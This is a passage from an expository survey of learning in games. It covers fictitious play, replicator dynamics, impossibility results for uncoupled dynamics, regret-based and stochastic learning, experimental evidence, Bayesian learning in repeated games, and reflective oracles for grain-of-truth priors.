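| 4 | Tails | Tails | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 7 | Tails | Tails | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 8 | Tails | Heads | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

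Row's choices come in runs of 3, 10, 18, 26 and 34 rounds. At the ends of these runs, heads makes up 100, 23, 68, 37 and 60 percent of Row's choices so far. The swings shrink, and the frequencies approach one half. But the choices never look random, and a Column player who noticed the runs could win nearly every round.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the same happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her paper begins on the page after Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Consider a game with value $v$ whose payoffs all lie between $-a$ and $a$. After $t$ rounds, let $V_i(t)$ be the total Row would have earned by choosing $i$ every time against Column's actual choices. Let $U_j(t)$ be the total Row's actual choices would have earned if Column had chosen $j$ every time. Row next picks the strategy with the largest $V_i$,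 and Column the one with the smallest $U_j$. Divided by $t$, these totals are payoffs against observed mixtures, so

$$\frac{\min_j U_j(t)}{t} \le v \le \frac{\max_i V_i(t)}{t}.$$

The proof uses induction on the size of the payoff table to show that the gap, $\max V - \min U$, becomes negligible compared with $t$. If each player has one strategy, the gap is always zero. The induction step assumes that the result holds for all smaller tables. Then, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a number $m$ such that $m$ rounds of fictitious play on a smaller table add less than $\varepsilon m/2$ to the gap. The proof next divides the play of the full game into blocks of $m$ rounds.

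- If some strategy is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect using a smaller table, and the gap grows by less than $\varepsilon m/2$.
- If every strategy is a best response at some moment in the block, the gap at the end is at most $4am$. No total changes by more than $a$ per round, so the $V_i$ finish within $2am$ of one another, and so do the $U_j$. The smallest $V_i$ can't exceed the largest $U_j$, because the payoff from the two observed mixtures, multiplied by $t$, lies between them.

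Counting from the last block of the second kind shows that the gap after $t$ rounds is less than $4am + \varepsilon t/2$. This is below $\varepsilon t$ once $t$ exceeds $8am/\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, both bounds converge to $v$. A similar estimate covers the case with no such block.

As Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, Brown had the players update their counts in turn, whereas in modern textbooks they update simultaneously. Robinson's proof covers both versions, and in her numerical examples the alternating version seemed to converge faster.

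Outside zero-sum games, players' frequencies can converge to an equilibrium while the players earn much less than they would in that equilibrium. Suppose that two people get 1 each if they go to the same one of two places and nothing otherwise, and that they start at different places. Each then goes where the other has just been, so they miss each other again. Each has now seen the other once at each place. If they break every such tie by returning to their original places, they never meet. Their frequencies converge to the equilibrium in which each player chooses each place with probability 1/2, but they earn nothing, while players who chose at random with those probabilities would meet half the time.

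Lloyd Shapley found a game in 1964 in which even the frequencies don't converge. In an equivalent form, Row wants to match Column's number and Column wants to be one step ahead of Row, with 1 following 3:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3. If fictitious play starts with both players choosing 1, Column switches to 2, then Row does, then Column switches to 3, and so on around the six cells where somebody wins. The players stay in successive cells for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds. In the long run each stay is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest stay always makes up almost a third of the history and the frequencies keep swinging. But in matching pennies, Row's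 runs eventually lengthen by only eight rounds at a time, so each run makes up a smaller share of the history than the one before.

The cycle is not bad for the players. Together they earn 1 in every round, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium.

Shapley's example needs three strategies for each player. Berger (2003) proved in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games* that a continuous-time version of fictitious play approaches equilibrium in every non-degenerate two-player game where one player has only two strategies.

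### Populations that imitate

Biologists and economists often model large populations with the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average:

$$\dot s_i(a) = s_i(a)\,\bigl[p_{ia}(s) - p_i(s)\bigr].$$

The dot stands for the rate of change. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* lists several kinds of behaviour that lead to this equation, including copying people who do better and repeating actions that gave high payoffs. In biology, an individual's payoff is its number of surviving offspring, which inherit its strategy.

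Like a map that only rescales probabilities, this dynamic can't introduce an unused strategy, because nobody is playing it for others to copy. A stationary state therefore need not be an equilibrium. In the coordination game, for example, the state in which every Row player chooses 1 and every Column player chooses 2 is stationary but not an equilibrium. If a few people in each population try the other number, they do better and others copy them, so a small disturbance moves the populations away from this state.

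At the 1994 seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull stated general results for processes of this kind. They require only that, if some strategies do better than average, at least one of them has a positive growth rate. A state is then an equilibrium if any of three conditions holds:

- it is stationary and every strategy is in use;
- it is stable, meaning that small disturbances don't lead the populations away from it;
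- the populations converge to it from a state in which every strategy is in use.

Weibull also considered innovative processes, in which people can take up strategies that nobody is using. For these, every stationary state is an equilibrium. The best-known example is the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic. Using the gains $g_{ia}(s)$ from the Nash map, we can write it as

$$\dot s_i(a) = g_{ia}(s) - s_i(a)\sum_b g_{ib}(s).$$

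This moves each population in the same direction as the Nash map. Biggar and colleagues trace it to Nash's 1950 existence proof, but the map comes from his 1951 proof.

None of these results guarantees that the populations converge. In matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ be the shares of Row and Column players who show heads. Under the replicator dynamic,

$$\dot x = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = 2y(1-y)(1-2x).$$

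The product $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ stays constant along a path, so the populations circle the equilibrium forever at a distance that depends on where they began. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives side-blotched lizards as a natural example of cycling. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males cooperate to keep out yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones. The proportions of the three rise and fall in turn.

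The outcome of adjustment also depends on who meets whom. Suppose animals contest food, and each is a Hawk or a Dove. A Hawk gets 2 against a Dove and −1 against another Hawk, while a Dove gets 1 against a Dove and 0 against a Hawk. In a single population with a share $h$ of Hawks, Hawks average $2-3h$ and Doves $1-h$. Hawks do better than Doves when $h$ is below 1/2 and worse when it is above, so the population settles at half and half. If instead owners of a territory always face intruders, and each group adjusts separately, half and half is unstable. A slight surplus of Hawks among owners makes Dove the better strategy for intruders, which makes Hawk still better for owners. The groups end up at an equilibrium in which one is all Hawks and the other all Doves.

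### Players who know only their own payoffs

Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic are uncoupled, because no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no uncoupled rule of a standard kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. Under these standard rules, strategies change smoothly in continuous time, each player's rate of change depends only on the current profile and that player's own payoffs, and small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially.

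Their proof uses three players in a ring, each with two strategies. Each player wants to differ from the next one. Player $i$ gets $a_i$ for choosing the first strategy when the next player chooses the second, 1 for choosing the second when the next player chooses the first, and nothing if they choose the same. All three numbers $a_i$ are close to 1. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses the first strategy. No pure profile is an equilibrium, because three players in a ring can't all differ from their neighbours. Player $i$ is indifferent when

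$$a_i(1-x_{i+1}) = x_{i+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_{i+1} = \frac{a_i}{1+a_i}.$$

If all the $a_i$ are 1, everyone's equilibrium probability is 1/2. Player 1's probability depends on $a_3$, which is part of player 3's payoffs and therefore can't affect player 1's rule. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Raise $a_3$ from 1 to 1.1. The equilibrium probability of player 1 rises to about 0.524, and those of players 2 and 3 stay at 1/2. A convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest there.
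2. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so the same rule applies in the original game. Varying $a_3$ shows that, whenever the other two are at 1/2, player 1 stays put at any probability near 1/2.
3. The same holds for each player, so near the equilibrium of the original game nobody corrects their own deviation.

If an equilibrium is stable, a small set of starting points around it must shrink in volume as the players adjust. To a first approximation, the set shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the players' corrections of their own deviations. That sum is zero here, so the equilibrium is not stable in the required sense.

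In *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) explain that the difficulty arises because the player can't distinguish the actual game from nearby games whose equilibria require a different position. Hart and Mas-Colell did not assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so making the players cleverer within the same limits would not help.

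Aumann and Brandenburger's first result is that rational players who know their own payoffs and one another's strategies are in an equilibrium. An uncoupled rule uses exactly this information, yet it can't always lead players to one.

If the players know what type of game they are in, they know something about each other's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, Row's payoffs determine Column's. Uncoupled rules converge in all zero-sum games, in games that can be solved by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, and in some other special classes.

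### Regret, random search and forecasts

Correlated equilibrium is easier to reach than Nash equilibrium. In regret matching, a procedure Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, each player calculates how much more each alternative would have earned in all the rounds where they made the same choice as last time. They switch to an alternative with a probability proportional to its average gain, and otherwise repeat their last choice.

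Suppose that in ten rounds of Aumann's game of chicken, Row swerved four times, three of them against a driver who swerved and once against one who went straight. Row earned $3 \times 6 + 2 = 20$ from those four rounds and would have earned 21 by going straight. Row's regret is therefore 0.1 per round over the ten rounds, so after swerving, Row goes straight in the next round with a small probability. If everyone follows this procedure, all positive regrets shrink to zero. No player could then have gained by consistently replacing one choice with another, so the record of play meets the definition of a correlated equilibrium. The players coordinate through their shared history instead of a mediator. The record may keep moving among correlated equilibria without settling on one.

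Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly suggest a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must enter through either the equilibrium concept or the process that leads to it.

Random search can reach a Nash equilibrium. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies players who see one another's choices in a repeated game. If the game has a pure equilibrium, they find one with probability 1 when each follows this rule: repeat your choice if nobody changed theirs between the last two rounds and yours was a best response, and otherwise pick at random. Play can settle only at a pure equilibrium, because anywhere else some player is not best responding and will eventually change their choice, which makes everyone pick at random again.

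Remembering two rounds rather than one matters. As *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) recounts, rules that use only the last round can succeed in all two-player games without ties among payoffs, but not in all three-player games without such ties.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's regret testing, published in 2006, works for mixed equilibria, and players can use it without knowing they have opponents. Each player keeps to one mixed strategy for a long period, with occasional experiments. If the experiments show that some pure strategy would have earned noticeably more, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random. In the long run, the players spend most of their time near an equilibrium, although chance sometimes moves them away from it.

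Such methods amount to trying possibilities until no player wants to switch strategies, and they can be very slow. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* shows that when $n$ players have two strategies each, any uncoupled rule needs, in the worst case, a number of rounds exponential in $n$ to reach even an approximate equilibrium.

A third approach gives players an internal state, such as a forecast. In matching pennies, players who respond to current payoffs circle the equilibrium. If they respond instead to where payoffs are heading, they turn a little earlier and spiral inward. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, call these rules higher-order. They proved that if a finite game has an isolated equilibrium in which every strategy has positive probability, then, under a mild regularity condition, some higher-order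 uncoupled rule converges to it from nearby starting points. This result covers Hart and Mas-Colell's ring, so standard rules fail there because they combine limited information with the lack of an internal state.

No single higher-order rule works in every game. Toonsi and Shamma constructed pairs of games in which any rule that converges to the fully mixed equilibrium of one game fails to converge to that of the other. Someone would therefore have to choose a rule to suit the game, which generally requires knowing everyone's payoffs. They also found that players can learn some mixed equilibria only by using rules with internal components that are unstable on their own, which makes these rules less believable as descriptions of how people behave.

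### A loop of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that in some games no deterministic, continuous rule converges, even if it uses every player's payoffs. Their definition of convergence requires the rule to leave every equilibrium unchanged. It also requires a continuous function of the profile that decreases along every path until the path reaches an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

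Their example is this game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had introduced in 1986:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row: 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are equilibria: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1), with Row's choice written first. Each cell differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's choice. Every mixture of two neighbouring cells is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

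Suppose a rule converges in the required sense. After enough time, it has carried every profile into a thin band around the loop. The space of all profiles has no holes, so we can gradually shrink a copy of the loop to a point within it. If we apply the rule for long enough to every stage of the shrinking, all the stages end up inside the band. The first stage is still the original loop, because the rule doesn't move equilibria. We would then have shrunk the loop to a point without leaving the band, which is impossible because the band has a hole in the middle.

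The result depends heavily on the definition of convergence. A simple rule is to choose one equilibrium, head straight for it from everywhere, and slow to a halt at any equilibrium on the way. Every path then ends at an equilibrium, even in this game. But the rule fails the definition because some paths start very close to one point on the loop and travel to another, so the height can't be equal at both.

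The game is also degenerate. Milionis and colleagues prove that the straight-line rule satisfies their full definition in every non-degenerate game. They extend the impossibility to a non-negligible set of games, but there they require every approximate equilibrium to be a resting point, even though a player who could still gain slightly might reasonably keep moving. The theorem does not cover random rules. Their conclusion that Nash equilibrium is "fundamentally incomplete" as a description of long-run behaviour is therefore stronger than the theorem alone supports.

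### Convergent rules that are hard to follow

The straight-line rule is a poor model of learning for a more basic reason: somebody has to find the equilibrium before players can use the rule. In February 2026, Biggar and colleagues formalized this objection by asking whether players could compute each step of a convergent rule in polynomial time, even if reaching equilibrium took exponentially many steps.

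No fast algorithm can compute a step of the straight-line rule unless P equals PPAD. The direction of a single step gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and we can search that line quickly because it passes through relatively few combinations of strategies in use. For each combination, we can solve linear equations to check whether that part of the line contains an equilibrium. A fast way to compute one step would therefore give a fast way to compute an equilibrium.

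Biggar and colleagues also constructed a rule that can send different profiles to different equilibria. In a non-degenerate game, which has an odd number of equilibria, the rule divides the space of profiles into one region for each equilibrium. It blends the directions near the boundaries so that the motion is continuous. If its steps were easy to compute in every such game, a randomised algorithm could quickly solve every problem in NP.

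They conjecture that every convergent rule has this defect. They have proved a weaker version for convergent rules whose progress towards equilibrium is easy to measure at each step. If such a rule lacked the defect, computers could solve every PPAD problem by local search, which means repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring candidate. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is possible.

The general conjecture is open, and the usual kind of proof is unlikely to settle it. Such a proof would treat the rule as a black box and compute an equilibrium from its outputs on a few well-chosen inputs. But a convergent rule could output tiny steps of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic on all of those inputs, and these steps can be computed without the rule. No known rule both converges in every non-degenerate game and has steps that are easy to compute.

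### How rare mistakes select a convention

In coordination games many simple rules converge, but the outcome depends on where the players start. Two 1993 papers, Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, showed that occasional mistakes can remove this dependence. In Young's model, people respond to a sample of past plays. In the other model, they usually choose a best response to what the population did last period, and occasionally choose at random.

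When 100 people play the coordination game with one another, choosing 1 is better for each person if more than a third of the others choose it. Moving the population from everyone choosing 2 to everyone choosing 1 takes 34 simultaneous mistakes, while moving it back takes about 67. When mistakes are independent and rare, 67 at once are vastly less likely than 34. As the probability of a mistake approaches zero, the share of time that the population spends at 1 therefore approaches 100 percent, whatever its starting point.

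In games with two players and two strategies each, this process favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, which need not be the better one. In the effort game where high effort is the better choice only if the partner is more than 60 percent likely to match it, about 40 mistakes are enough to move the population from high effort to low, but it takes about 60 to move it back. The population therefore spends most of its time at low effort, although everyone would earn twice as much at high effort.

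The result is striking because no one in these models reasons about risk dominance. Its weakness is that the change can take a very long time. If each of the 100 people has a 5 percent chance of choosing the wrong number, the probability of 34 mistakes in one period is about $10^{-19}$. Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993 that change can be much faster if people interact only with their neighbours. On a circle where everyone plays with the two people beside them, one neighbour who chooses 1 is enough to make 1 the better choice, so two adjacent mistakes can spread around the whole circle. The result also depends on mistakes being about equally likely in every state of the population. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that if mistake rates can vary with the state, then for any strict equilibrium there are rates that select it.

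### Experienced players

Professional football offers a good test of mixed equilibrium. A penalty kick takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper must choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. The game is zero-sum, the stakes are high, and both players have long experience. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 penalties from European leagues. The table shows how often the kicker scored. The natural side is the side to which the kicker finds it easier to shoot.

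| | Goalkeeper: other side | Goalkeeper: natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker: other side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kicker: natural side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

In equilibrium, the kicker should choose the natural side 61.5 percent of the time and the goalkeeper 58.0 percent. The observed figures were 60.0 and 57.7 percent. For most of the players with at least 30 recorded penalties, success rates on the two sides did not differ significantly, and their choices showed no clear dependence on earlier ones. The overall figures are averages over many kickers and goalkeepers, and Nash's mass-action interpretation describes averages of this kind.

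Inexperienced people can be far from equilibrium. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play a version of matching pennies once. Row got 80 cents for a match and 40 otherwise, while Column got 80 for a mismatch and 40 otherwise. Row players chose the first strategy 48 percent of the time, close to the equilibrium value of one half. Goeree and Holt then changed only Row's payoff when both players chose their first strategy:

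| Row's payoff | Row's first strategy: equilibrium | Observed | Column's first strategy: equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row's equilibrium probability depends on Column's payoffs, which did not change. But the Row players responded to their own payoffs, and the Column players largely anticipated this.

These people had no chance to learn, so their choices don't count against the mass-action interpretation. The traveller's dilemma is a harder case. Two players each claim an amount. Both receive the lower amount, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays an equal penalty. If the bonus is larger than the smallest possible step between claims, each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. In Goeree and Holt's single-play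 version, with claims from 180 to 300 cents, about 80 percent of players claimed the minimum when the bonus was 180 cents, but about 80 percent made claims near the maximum when it was 5 cents.

In 1999, Monica Capra, Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Holt had people play a similar game for ten rounds. Claims fell towards the equilibrium when penalties were large, but stayed near the maximum throughout when they were smallest. When the bonus is small, a player who doesn't undercut loses very little, while one who undercuts too far loses a great deal. The players with the smallest penalties therefore had little reason to move towards the equilibrium as they gained experience.

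## Players who learn by predicting each other

In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent draws every choice from one fixed mixture, even when the choices plainly follow a pattern. A more capable player would consider many strategies the opponent might be using, including ones that react to earlier rounds, and learn from experience which is right. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives a choice, or probabilities for several choices, after every possible history of play. Suppose each player starts with a prior (a probability distribution over the others' strategies), updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and always plays a best response to the updated beliefs. Each player knows only their own payoffs, sees everyone's choices, and discounts later rounds by a constant factor.

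### If nobody rules out what happens

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which such players approach equilibrium. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution over infinite courses of play that the players' actual strategies produce. Let $\mu^i$ be the distribution that player $i$ expects, given $i$'s own strategy and prior. The condition is that, for every player $i$ and every event $E$,

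$$\text{if } \mu(E) > 0, \text{ then } \mu^i(E) > 0.$$

The theorem is that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1 play eventually becomes and remains $\varepsilon$-like an approximate equilibrium (with error $\varepsilon$) of the repeated game. "$\varepsilon$-like" means that the actual strategies and the equilibrium give nearly the same probabilities to what happens in the rest of the game, except for some courses of play whose total probability is below $\varepsilon$.

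The condition covers events that only an infinite record of play could confirm, such as heads making up exactly half of all choices in the long run. A player who thinks an opponent's long-run frequency of heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 gives that event probability zero, even though they give every finite record of play a positive probability. A simpler requirement, called a "grain of truth", guarantees the condition. Each player's prior must give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using.

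The following example simplifies one of Kalai and Lehrer's. Two people repeat the prisoner's dilemma in which they get 5 each if both cooperate, 3 each if both defect, and 6 and 1 if only one defects. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Each player thinks the other is using one of three strategies:

| Strategy | Prior | After one round of cooperation | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
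| Always defect | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate twice, then defect | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Cooperate until someone defects | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

The middle strategy also defects forever if the other player defects early. Against this prior, the best response is the last strategy in the table, which earns a discounted total of 39.8 on average, compared with 32.1 for defecting at once. Both players therefore use it and cooperate forever, and after three rounds each is certain of what the other is doing. This is an equilibrium of the repeated game, because a player who defected would get a total of 33 from then on instead of 50. It is not a series of equilibria of the single game, because the only equilibrium there is for both to defect.

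If the priors are 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03 instead, defecting at once is the best response, and both players defect forever. That is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

The proof first shows that the players learn to predict what will happen. This is easiest to see if the opponent's strategy is pure and the player's prior gives it probability $w$. The prior then gives the opponent's actual sequence of choices a probability of at least $w$, however long the game lasts. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the player gave to the opponent's actual choice in each round, so every round in which the player gave that choice a probability of 1/2 or less at least halves the product. There can be at most $\log_2(1/w)$ such rounds. If the player gave the true strategy a probability of 1/1000, there are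 at most nine, even in an infinite game.

Players can accurately predict what happens and still be wrong about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The two pessimists, for example, never find out how the other would have responded to cooperation. Kalai and Lehrer handle this by constructing another set of strategies that leads to nearly the same play, but in which each player would respond to a departure as the others expect.

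Their players' rules are uncoupled but use memory, which the standard rules in Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem do not. In repeated matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2 in every round, whatever the discount factor. If the condition holds in this game, the players must end up behaving almost as if they were tossing coins, even though a player who maximises against a prior never needs to randomise.

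### Priors that leave out the best response

No prior allows a player to predict every possible opponent. For any forecasting method, some possible opponent plays tails whenever the forecast gives heads a probability above 1/2, and heads otherwise. Against that opponent, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. A prior must therefore concentrate on a limited set of strategies, and the theorem applies only if the prior suitably covers the opponent's actual strategy.

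*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows how hard it is to choose such a set without assuming an equilibrium from the start. In Nachbar's example, each player of matching pennies thinks that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. Learning works well within this set. If a player initially considers the three equally likely and the opponent shows heads ten times in a row, the player becomes 99.9 percent sure that the opponent always shows heads.

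But a player who can learn this should act on it. One best response for Row, who wants to match, is to choose either side in the first round and then keep showing whatever Column showed in that round. This strategy is not among the three that Column considers possible. Similarly, one best response for Column is to keep showing the opposite of Row's first choice.

Suppose both show heads in the first round. From then on, Row always shows heads, Column always shows tails, and Row loses every time. Row has seen one head followed by tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so Row remains certain that Column is tossing a fair coin, however long the run of tails. In a game where both players want to match, the same priors can keep them mismatched forever.

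The players would be in equilibrium if both tossed coins. However, Nachbar points out that coin-tossing is optimal for a player throughout the game only if the prior gives no weight to the two constant strategies. In that case, the players would already have equilibrium beliefs before the first round.

Adding more strategies to the prior does not solve the problem. Nachbar considers sets of strategies that are "neutral", meaning roughly that membership does not depend on the payoffs, who the player is or the names of the choices. The set must also include simple variants of its members, such as a strategy that does the opposite of another. If it includes a strategy that randomises, it must also include a pure strategy that makes only choices the randomising one might make. He proves that in matching pennies, battle of the sexes and various coordination games, no prior lets a player both learn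 to predict every strategy in the set and find a best response within it. In every two-player game where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, the same holds for at least one player if the players are impatient enough.

The proof for matching pennies starts with any pure strategy in Row's set. By neutrality, Column's set contains a strategy that shows the opposite side after every history. If Row can learn to predict that opponent, Row will eventually foresee losing every round and could do better by tossing a coin, so the pure strategy is not a best response. A strategy that randomises can't be a best response either, because every pure strategy it might produce would then also be a best response, and at least one of those is in Row's set.

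Suppose, for example, that the set contains every strategy that depends on at most the last ten rounds. A player needs a memory longer than ten rounds to learn which one the opponent uses, so the best response lies outside the set. Raising the limit to a hundred rounds makes the best response more complicated too. Fictitious play has the same defect. An impatient Bayesian who starts with a certain prior over fixed mixtures would follow it, but a player who follows it is not using a fixed mixture.

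Nachbar claims only that learning is not guaranteed to succeed. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar requires players to predict too much. A player needs to predict only the play that results when both players choose best responses, not every strategy in the set. Norman calls the opponent in Nachbar's proof an "evil twin". In a coordination game, an evil twin who always prevents a match also hurts himself, so players can reasonably leave him out of their priors. Norman shows that Bayesian learning can then reach equilibrium in many coordination games. In matching pennies, though, the evil twin wins every round, so Nachbar's problem remains.

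### Players with private tastes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, put no restrictions on the players' priors or forecasting methods. Their players repeat matching pennies for prizes. Column buys Row an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. Row buys Column a coke if Row shows heads and Column tails, and a bag of chips if Row shows tails and Column heads. Each player knows how much they like each outcome but not how much the other does. These tastes are drawn independently from a continuous range before the first round and then stay fixed.

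Suppose first that the players care only about the current round, and that both predict each other well. Column has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, so Row expects tails next and plans to show tails. Column foresees this and shows heads, so Row's prediction is wrong. The same thing happens whenever either player is sure to choose one side, because the other player foresees it and responds with certainty, which gives the first player a reason to switch. Both can therefore predict well only if both randomise.

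A rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent. Say that after ten rounds Column expects Row to show heads with probability 0.127. Column is indifferent if

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

Column's forecast of Row depends on Column's prior and the record of play, not on how much Column likes chips. Ten rounds have about a million possible records, so Column could hold at most about a million forecasts at that point. Each forecast gives one equation of this kind, and tastes drawn from a continuous range have probability zero of satisfying any of them. The same holds after any number of rounds, so with probability 1 neither player is ever indifferent, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

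Foster and Young prove that players who care about the future do no better, although such players could in principle settle into a predictable pattern that depends on each other's past choices. They start with a two-person zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives all pure strategies positive probability, and change its payoffs by small random amounts. For almost all such changes, it is certain that at least one player's average squared forecasting error does not go to zero and that play does not come close to equilibrium.

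The reason is that in a nearly zero-sum game, two players who both forecast well can't both expect to win much. If either became predictable, the other could win a round for certain and then toss coins, which would be worth more than either expects. So both must randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence among the payoffs that has probability zero.

An outside observer may still see something like equilibrium, because the long-run frequencies of heads and tails can approach their equilibrium values, as they do in fictitious play. Harsanyi's small private inclinations could also make choices look random if they changed every round, but here each player's tastes stay fixed. In regret testing, which Foster and Young published later, players get near equilibrium because they search at random instead of always choosing a best response to a forecast.

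### Programs that can ask about each other

Both impossibility results depend on how players respond to a forecast. A player who predicts another by imitating the other's reasoning faces an infinite regress if the other does the same. For example, if the players are computer programs that know each other's code, Row's program can run Column's to predict its move, but Column's program then runs Row's, and neither ever finishes.

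Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proposed a way out. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. A reflective oracle $O$ answers questions of the form "Does program $M$ output 1 with a probability above $p$?", where $M$ may itself consult the oracle. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, the definition is

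$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid paradox. Consider a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would fail in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed.

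A player can use the oracle to find a best response. Suppose that winning at matching pennies pays 1 and losing pays 0, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that Row and Column show heads. Row's program refers to a second program, which outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{(\text{payoff from heads}) - (\text{payoff from tails}) + 1}{2} = \frac{y - (1-y) + 1}{2} = y.$$

Row asks whether this probability is above 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is 1. Column does the same with its own probability, which the formula gives as $1 - x$. If $y$ were above 1/2, Row would always show heads, Column would always show tails, and $y$ would be 0. If $y$ were below 1/2, Row would always show tails, Column would always show heads, and $y$ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $y$ is 1/2, and the same reasoning gives $x = 1/2$. The randomness in this mixed equilibrium comes from the oracle's random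 answers.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs of this kind play an equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the programs' queries. They also prove that for every equilibrium of a finite game whose payoffs are rational numbers, some reflective oracle makes the programs play it.

The proof that reflective oracles exist is a fixed-point argument much like the one in Nash's 1950 note. A candidate oracle specifies a probability for every answer and for the output of every program. The proof maps each candidate to the set of candidates that would be consistent with it, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives a candidate that is consistent with itself. For suitable finite collections of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues can instead construct a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers, so any method of finding an equilibrium also finds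 an oracle for those questions.

They were interested in artificial agents and wanted a theory in which an agent treats other agents as ordinary parts of its surroundings, like rocks or clouds. Classical game theory instead lists the players separately from everything else.

### Priors that include their own best responses

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a large set of strategies that contains best responses to priors over the set itself. The set consists of all strategies a program with access to a given oracle can carry out, including every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out.

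Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, gave a fuller account, with Leike and Taylor among the authors. The construction has three parts:

1. Some programs run forever without producing a choice. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the available choices, so every program on the list of all programs represents a strategy.
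2. Since the strategies form a list, a prior can give each of them positive probability. The mixture of all the strategies, weighted in this way, is also in the set.
3. To find a best response to this prior, a program compares the long-run value of each choice by asking the oracle. If two values are exactly equal, the oracle's answer may be random, and either choice is optimal. This best response uses only a program and the oracle, so it belongs to the set, and the other players' priors give it positive probability.

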